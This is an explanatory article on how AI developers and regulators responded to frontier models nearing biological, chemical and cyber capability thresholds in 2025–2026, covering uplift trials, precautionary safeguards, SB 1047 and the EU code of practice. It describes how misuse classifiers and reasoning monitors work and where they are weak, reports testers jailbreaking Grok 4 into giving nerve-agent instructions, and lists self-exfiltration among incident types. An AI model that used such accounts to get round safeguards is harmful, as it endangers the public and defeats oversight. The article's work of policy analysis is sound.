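# How regulators responded when AI developers reported reaching dangerous capability thresholds, 2025 to 2026

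## Capability thresholds and the law before May 2025

A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks, which also list the safeguards each threshold triggers. The frameworks cover very large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They do not cover everyday problems like biased answers.

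At first the thresholds had little practical effect, because developers could report that their models were still too weak to reach them. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a similar statement in July. In spring 2025 there was little law that anyone outside those companies could use to hold them to the safeguards they had promised.

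### How a safety framework works

To set a capability threshold, a developer picks a way in which someone might kill a great many people, works out what prevents that person from doing it today, and describes the ability in a model that would remove the obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

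OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds conditions that a threat must meet to get this treatment. OpenAI must be able to identify a plausible way for the model to cause the harm, and to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must either happen at once or have no feasible remedy.

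Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires full testing of a model if its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) is at least four times that of the last model Anthropic fully tested, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Testers use a version of the model without its trained refusals, because an attacker might steal the model or find a way around them. They give it the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could have, and they forecast how far its scores will rise before the next round of tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, sets a score in advance for each test as a warning sign, and can order slower studies, including laboratory work, if the automated results are unclear. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for its tests, which is meant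 to be triggered before a model reaches the dangerous capability level.

Such tests are often inconclusive. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but a pass may show only that the test was too easy, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic committed to showing that a model is far enough below the threshold and, if it cannot, to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Applying a threshold's safeguards for this reason, without finding that the model has crossed it, is called a precautionary activation. Anthropic expected that this in-between state might last for a "substantial period".

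OpenAI's rule leaves more to judgement. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and may conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more research is needed. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross the threshold, before any formal decision. Google DeepMind promises an assessment and a response plan after an alert.

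The table gives the three companies' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as of May 2025. OpenAI's covered only biological and chemical weapons.

| Threshold | Ability that crosses it | What the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them | ASL-3 safeguards for both deployment and security |
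| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "substantially uplift" the weapons development of state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | ASL-4 safeguards, to be specified later |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat with no human involved | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
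| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", so that a mass-casualty attack comes substantially closer to reach | Security at about level 2 on a scale by the research institute RAND, and an internal review of the safeguards before general release |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3. Its deployment part calls for several layers of defence against misuse, which Anthropic must test with simulated attackers and keep monitoring after release. Its security part protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without safeguards. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that target the company specifically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have told a regulator what would count as safe enough at the upper levels,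 because Anthropic had not yet written ASL-4 and OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for its Critical level.

OpenAI used the same two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and building working exploits for them with no human help. Google DeepMind also had cyber levels. Anthropic had none in May 2025, but it had promised to keep assessing cyber abilities and decide later whether they needed a threshold.

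### Uplift, and the problem of the baseline

"Significantly help", "counterfactual assistance" and "significantly assist" all refer to uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than without it. A model that recites textbook facts about a pathogen provides little uplift, since those facts are also in a library, but one that can work out why a beginner's laboratory procedure keeps failing might provide a lot.

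Much depends on what "without it" means, and the three companies define it differently. Anthropic compares an attacker who has full access to the model with one who has the online resources of 2023, and assumes that both have funding and up to a year but start with no specialist knowledge. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is the same attacker with no generative AI. All three baselines exclude the latest models. If each new model were compared only with last year's, small improvements could add up to a large one without the developer ever recording significant uplift. Anthropic says, similarly, that it wants to know how much risk the current generation of models is creating, and concedes that the comparison "is hard to make in practice".

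None of the three frameworks gives a number for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it kept a confidential list of worrying abilities that it planned to share with government AI safety institutes. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, noted in its comparison of company frameworks that the field had no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. A regulator could not have determined from the published text alone whether a model had crossed a threshold.

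### Why laws count computation

Legislators trying to regulate the same models have mostly relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its category for the most advanced models, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set its threshold at 10^26.

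The figure is practical to use because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two people who calculate it should get roughly the same answer. Capability can be measured only once there is a model to test, and the result varies with how hard the testers try. The tests also change quickly. Anthropic stopped naming specific tests in its policy in October 2024, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for its board of directors to approve in advance. A statute would be even harder to keep up to date.

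Computation is a poor guide to danger, though, and becomes a worse one over time. Anthropic's policy glossary describes FLOP as an indirect indicator of a model's potential capabilities. In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024. It estimates that better algorithms had the same effect as a further 2.8-fold increase each year, and guesses informally that improvements made after training added roughly another factor of 3. Together, the last two gains would let a developer match a given model a year later with about an eighth of the computation. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP could then be matched with around 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the legal threshold would stay the same. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning were unlocking new capabilities with less training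 than before.

A FLOP threshold can be useful if it only determines which developers have to test their models. It is much less convincing as a test of whether a model is dangerous. This distinction matters for judging what happened to SB 1047.

### What bound developers in spring 2025

The broadest promise was made on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary, and the text set no penalty for breaking them. Each company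 chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it explained the change in public. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the deal in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The UK government also announced that 27 countries had agreed at the summit to develop shared thresholds of their own, but this was a plan for future work and bound no developer.

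METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published company frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. But a company could easily loosen its own framework. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, in which case it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI had a similar but stricter clause, which required it to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on what other developers did. These clauses are reasonable, since one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor offers the same dangerous ability to anyone who asks. The same reasoning is a strong argument for a law that binds every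 developer.

No one outside the AI developers had the power to check what they reported. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied ASL-3, narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also lists lapses it found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right, but the public had to rely on the company's own assessment.

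US federal rules on AI had shrunk. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) included provisions for developers to share model safety information with the government, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The European Union had passed its AI Act, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply until 2 August 2025, more than two months after Anthropic's announcement.

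California had come closest to a binding rule. In August 2024 its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. It targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which amounted to a rough test for uplift.

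Before training a model, a developer covered by the bill would have had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure and publish a redacted copy. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, and the protocol had to describe when it would do so. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From January 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement to the state's Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent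 threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide whether the law applied. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, so regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not consider where and how people used a system, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were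 heading, and he pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing.

The objection to counting computation has some force, as Anthropic's own growth figures suggest. It fits SB 1047 less well than the veto message implies. The bill used computation and cost to decide which developers had to look for danger, but the ban on release depended on the risk that the model itself posed. Newsom was right that a dangerous small model would have escaped. Catching it would have meant testing far more developers' models, however, and he proposed no other trigger. (Wiener and the governor's office still disagreed about the veto in 2026, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.)

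After the veto, no government yet had a law specific to frontier models that required a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, report the results, or hold a model back. A developer whose tests gave worrying results in spring 2025 had promised the public stronger safeguards, and general law on negligence and misleading statements still applied to it. Anthropic had also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than its standard safeguards provided, but it did not name the agency, and its board could remove the promise by amending the policy.

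## May to September 2025: developers report models that may have crossed a threshold

Between May and August 2025, three companies released four models that they could not show were below a threshold for biological or related weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. Google DeepMind published a warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The companies activated safeguards for all four models as a precaution, and none said that its model had crossed the threshold. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from system cards (Google calls them model cards), in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

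### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was confident only that the model fell short of CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes.

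Anthropic's testing method made an answer like this likely. Most of its tests are "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has crossed one. A "rule-in" test, which could show that a model has crossed, is much harder to run because it requires reliable success at realistic tasks and typically a trial with human participants. So when Opus 4 did well, Anthropic had reason to doubt that the model was below the threshold but had not shown that it was above it.

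The most informative test was an uplift trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, the consultancy, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent (each plus or minus 13 points), which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

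Before the trial, Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below the first figure, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The size of the trial supports that caution. If the margins of error are taken at face value, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6, a range that includes both figures. Anthropic also warned that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attack, which takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill.

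The other tests gave mixed results. In the two virology tasks in the table, the model had to use software tools to complete the design and laboratory steps for obtaining a virus. It had five attempts at each task.

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out, above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
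| Virology task 2 | The same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on the first virology task, but Anthropic wrote only that the two results raised its level of concern. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. The questions with images were no longer useful because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes by the model that would have stopped many attackers. Sonnet 4 scored between the two lines on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2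 safeguards. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions without a formula, after one internal team wrote up the evidence and another criticised it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stronger protection, whether or not the model had shown a need for it. Anthropic made this decision before the results were in because it wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them. It added that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. In its announcement, Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed the model did not need them.

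### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, making it the company's first model at that level. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

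The most quoted result came from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the model for OpenAI. Its World-Class Biology test contains questions that only a small number of scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten that depended on a thorough search of the literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This is good evidence that the new model was better at finding and combining obscure publications, but it is a poor measure of the model's general ability in biology because SecureBio chose questions that o3 was weak on.

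The model did no better than o3 on most other tests. Like o3, it failed the 15 hard questions that SecureBio gave it from its own Virology Capabilities Test. It scored no higher than earlier models on OpenAI's set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions. Its score for spotting errors in published laboratory protocols was the best so far, but below the median of 42 per cent for scientists with doctorates.

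OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They thought it could save users days of research, but would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Novices, the group the threshold is about, would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

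The novices took part in a different exercise. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology sat two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous agents, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent for one dangerous agent and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent for another. OpenAI concluded that the model had no large effect, but the study had the statistical power to detect only a large one. Participants also used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards in place, because the aim was to test those safeguards. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the unprotected model could help a novice, and OpenAI's list of capability tests includes no trial in which novices used the unprotected model.

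The deciding factor for OpenAI was the accumulation of small gains. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that a series of steps could carry a model over the threshold even if each step looked minor. The same problem led all three companies to measure uplift against tools that predate the latest models.

OpenAI's reason for the next activation was different. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company repeated that it had no definitive evidence, and explained that it was treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio found the model about level with o3:

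| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No figure |

OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, although it did treat another model with nearly the same scores that way. A regulator who had only the scores could not have predicted which model would get the stronger safeguards, because OpenAI's decision also depended on how it expected its models to develop.

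### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold, the company's early warning, for CBRN uplift. The company also said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the critical level itself. The card's results table lists this question as needing more evaluation.

The evidence was mostly expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that at some stages it gave substantial help beyond what web searches provide. Google DeepMind published no figures from this survey and kept the scenarios secret to prevent misuse. The model also beat earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry. Some of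 its longer answers were potentially usable, but it did not consistently get through all the steps where an attacker would be likely to fail.

Deep Think and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro both set off alerts for their ability to help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind responded with mitigations and more frequent tests, and concluded that neither model had reached the critical level. OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in 2026.

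### The safeguards

All three companies made similar assumptions about attackers. Making a biological weapon takes a long time and many steps, so someone relying on a model would need its help repeatedly over weeks or months. The companies therefore focused most on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic said it was not trying to block isolated facts that anyone can look up.

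Anthropic's main defence is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers, and cut off answers containing a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring after the fact to find attacks that the classifiers missed, and pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks.

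OpenAI's filter has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether each answer is safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content, and about a third of the items it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content. It also bans users who seek help with weapons and may report extreme cases to the police. Before release, British government testers found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the same task and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure.

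Google DeepMind described similar measures in less detail: blocking dangerous answers, limiting how fast users can use the model, having people review suspicious conversations, and disabling accounts. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case for release.

Anthropic announced the largest security change. The company listed more than 100 controls on its model weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them at the limited speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

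The safeguards were costly, and no government had required them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its early 2026 revision, Anthropic said its policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers and judged that ASL-3 had proved feasible. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the classifiers exist, and its earlier models ran without them. A voluntary threshold can change what a company does, at least while the company can afford the safeguards.

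### Two objections and the replies

One objection was that ChatGPT agent did not look much more dangerous than earlier models. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, published in the newsletter Transformer the day after release, reported that the product had improved on World-Class Biology but performed much like o3 on some other benchmarks. It was fair to wonder why ChatGPT agent needed special safeguards when o3 had not.

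Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, replied to sceptics in a social media post, which Fortune quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025). He said that in 2024 models may have offered only what a search engine could find, but that this was no longer true. He accepted that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. This is a good defence of the precaution, but it does less to explain the timing. If many small gains had brought OpenAI's models close to the High threshold, then o3 was close to it too, and the flat scores are at least as much evidence that the safeguards came late as that the alarm was exaggerated.

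Critics objected to changes Anthropic had made to its promises. One was an amendment on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard, that stopped requiring the standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had excluded only insiders who were highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". Critics replied that the exemption appeared to cover any employee with access to systems that process model weights, and that nobody outside the company knew how many people that was. They also objected to a company weakening a standard just before it had to meet it.

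Anthropic activated ASL-3 under a weaker standard than the one in force two weeks earlier. It defends the change by saying that it had designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. It recorded the amendment in its public list of changes, and its announcement said that it still had to work on sophisticated insider threats. The narrower standard may well be the realistic one, since theft by a trusted engineer is among the hardest kinds to prevent. But Anthropic did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the change was minor.

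The journalist Garrison Lovely found that Anthropic had also dropped an older promise. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), a company spokesperson called that version outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this, but noted that the policy still lacked the specific warning-sign tests included in the original promise. In the comments on the article, he called the change to the security standard the more serious retreat. Anthropic denied that it could rewrite its policy at will, because the board must approve changes after consulting a trust set up to hold the company to its mission. This process is a real check, although Anthropic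 designed it and runs it.

### The developers that announced nothing

Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made no comparable announcements in these months. Transformer reported that xAI had released Grok 4 in July without any safety information, and that testers got the model to give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

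SecureBio included Grok 4 in the comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 51.4 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, just behind GPT-5, and 51.7 per cent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, ahead of both GPT-5 and o3. It was about ten points behind GPT-5 on World-Class Biology. The scores show that Grok 4, which was on the market, was broadly similar to a model that OpenAI treated as High, but they do not show that it had crossed anyone's threshold. Its developer, xAI, had said nothing about where it stood in relation to such thresholds.

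By September xAI was publishing more. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a policy of refusing clearly harmful requests, with particular emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. Regulators cannot tell from a safeguard like this what the model could do for someone who got around it.

Meta was still releasing powerful models whose weights anyone could download, which raised a different difficulty. Most of the safeguards described above work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone with a copy can run it without the classifiers and monitoring, and the developer cannot cut off their access by banning an account. If such a model appeared to be near a threshold, its developer would have to decide what to do before release, because there would be no practical way to recall the weights afterwards.

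The companies that gave warnings had sometimes been late with their safety documents. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which a spokesperson had called "forthcoming" a week earlier. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing it.

### What governments had to go on

A law requiring developers to act once they found that a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold would not have applied to any of the four releases. Anthropic had not determined whether a threshold had been crossed, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, and Google DeepMind wanted further study. A law that applied whenever a company could not rule out the danger would have covered all four. But a company can influence what it is able to rule out by choosing which tests to run and how hard to look, so such a law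 would also need to set a minimum standard of testing.

The companies also held most of the evidence. Anthropic withheld some of its biological thresholds and results from the public, though it shared the full assessment with its outside testers. OpenAI published a summary of a longer internal report on its safeguards. Publishing a detailed account of where a model helps an attacker would itself help attackers, but that is not a reason to withhold the details from a regulator with secure facilities. In one area, the US government already knew more than the developer. Its National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results.

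Disclosure also put companies at a disadvantage. A company that announced a precautionary activation took on expensive safeguards, wrongly refused some customers and drew headlines about biological weapons, while one that published nothing could sell a similar model without any of these problems. Barak and others harshly criticised xAI for its conduct over Grok 4, but almost no other sanction was available.

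In May and July, no frontier-model law yet bound Anthropic or OpenAI. The European Union's rules began to apply the day after Google DeepMind's warning and five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

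## July and August 2025: the EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, seven weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Those rules let the Commission's AI Office find out how a developer had tested a dangerous model and why it had released it. The developer still set its own thresholds and decided whether the risk was acceptable.

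### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI fall on developers of models with systemic risk. A model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This partly addresses Governor Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models, but only if the Commission or the panel identifies them.

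The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the notice can arrive before there is a finished model to test. A developer that argues its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk must show this, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category.

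Articles 53 and 54 set more basic duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU also needs a representative there, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the text in *Article 55* on its website about the Act.

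These duties apply whether or not a developer has found anything worrying, so they also bind a company that merely cannot rule out a danger. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. Unlike California's SB 1047, it does not explicitly ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

The EU code fills in much of this detail. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance or show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. Under Article 55, regulators presume that a developer is complying only if it follows a formal European standard, and none yet existed for these duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstated the benefit of signing the code when it described that benefit as a "presumption of conformity".

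### From framework to release decision

Independent experts wrote the code in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of that chapter, which has ten commitments.

A developer that signs the code must first write a safety framework that describes its risk tiers, outlines the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer must also review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason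 to think the framework is failing, and explain every change.

The developer then identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Under the code, a developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm. This list of risks is broader than some companies' own. For example, Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks in May 2025, and the code would have required it to set one.

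For each risk, the developer gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, and the code suggests 20 business days is enough for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched for them early and found none, or the model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one. How well these rules work depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets phrases like "state of the art".

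The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using risk tiers it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, like the thresholds in the companies' existing frameworks, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. In making the decision, the developer adds a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is too high, the developer may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The AI Office does not approve the tiers or the release in advance.

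Safeguards against misuse must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The code gives examples, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting access to vetted users, but does not require a particular set. For security, the developer must specify which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, described as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also include insiders, defined broadly enough to cover senior managers and researchers. Anthropic's amendment of 14 May, which removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard, is hard to reconcile with that definition.

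The developer explains all this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The code also requires the company to define clearly who is responsible for risk, and the executive who monitors risk management may not also run research or product development.

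Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. These deadlines also apply if the developer has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
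| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. None of these deadlines applies to a worrying test result. A developer that discovers before release that its model may have crossed a threshold includes this in the Model Report. If the model is already on the market, the developer must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". The developer may therefore have nothing to file on the day it first sees the result.

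### A model in Claude Opus 4's position

If Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in autumn 2025, as a signatory and with the test results it had in May, it would first have notified the Commission that training would pass 10^25 FLOP. The drafters' opening statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, names Opus 4 as an example of a systemic-risk model.

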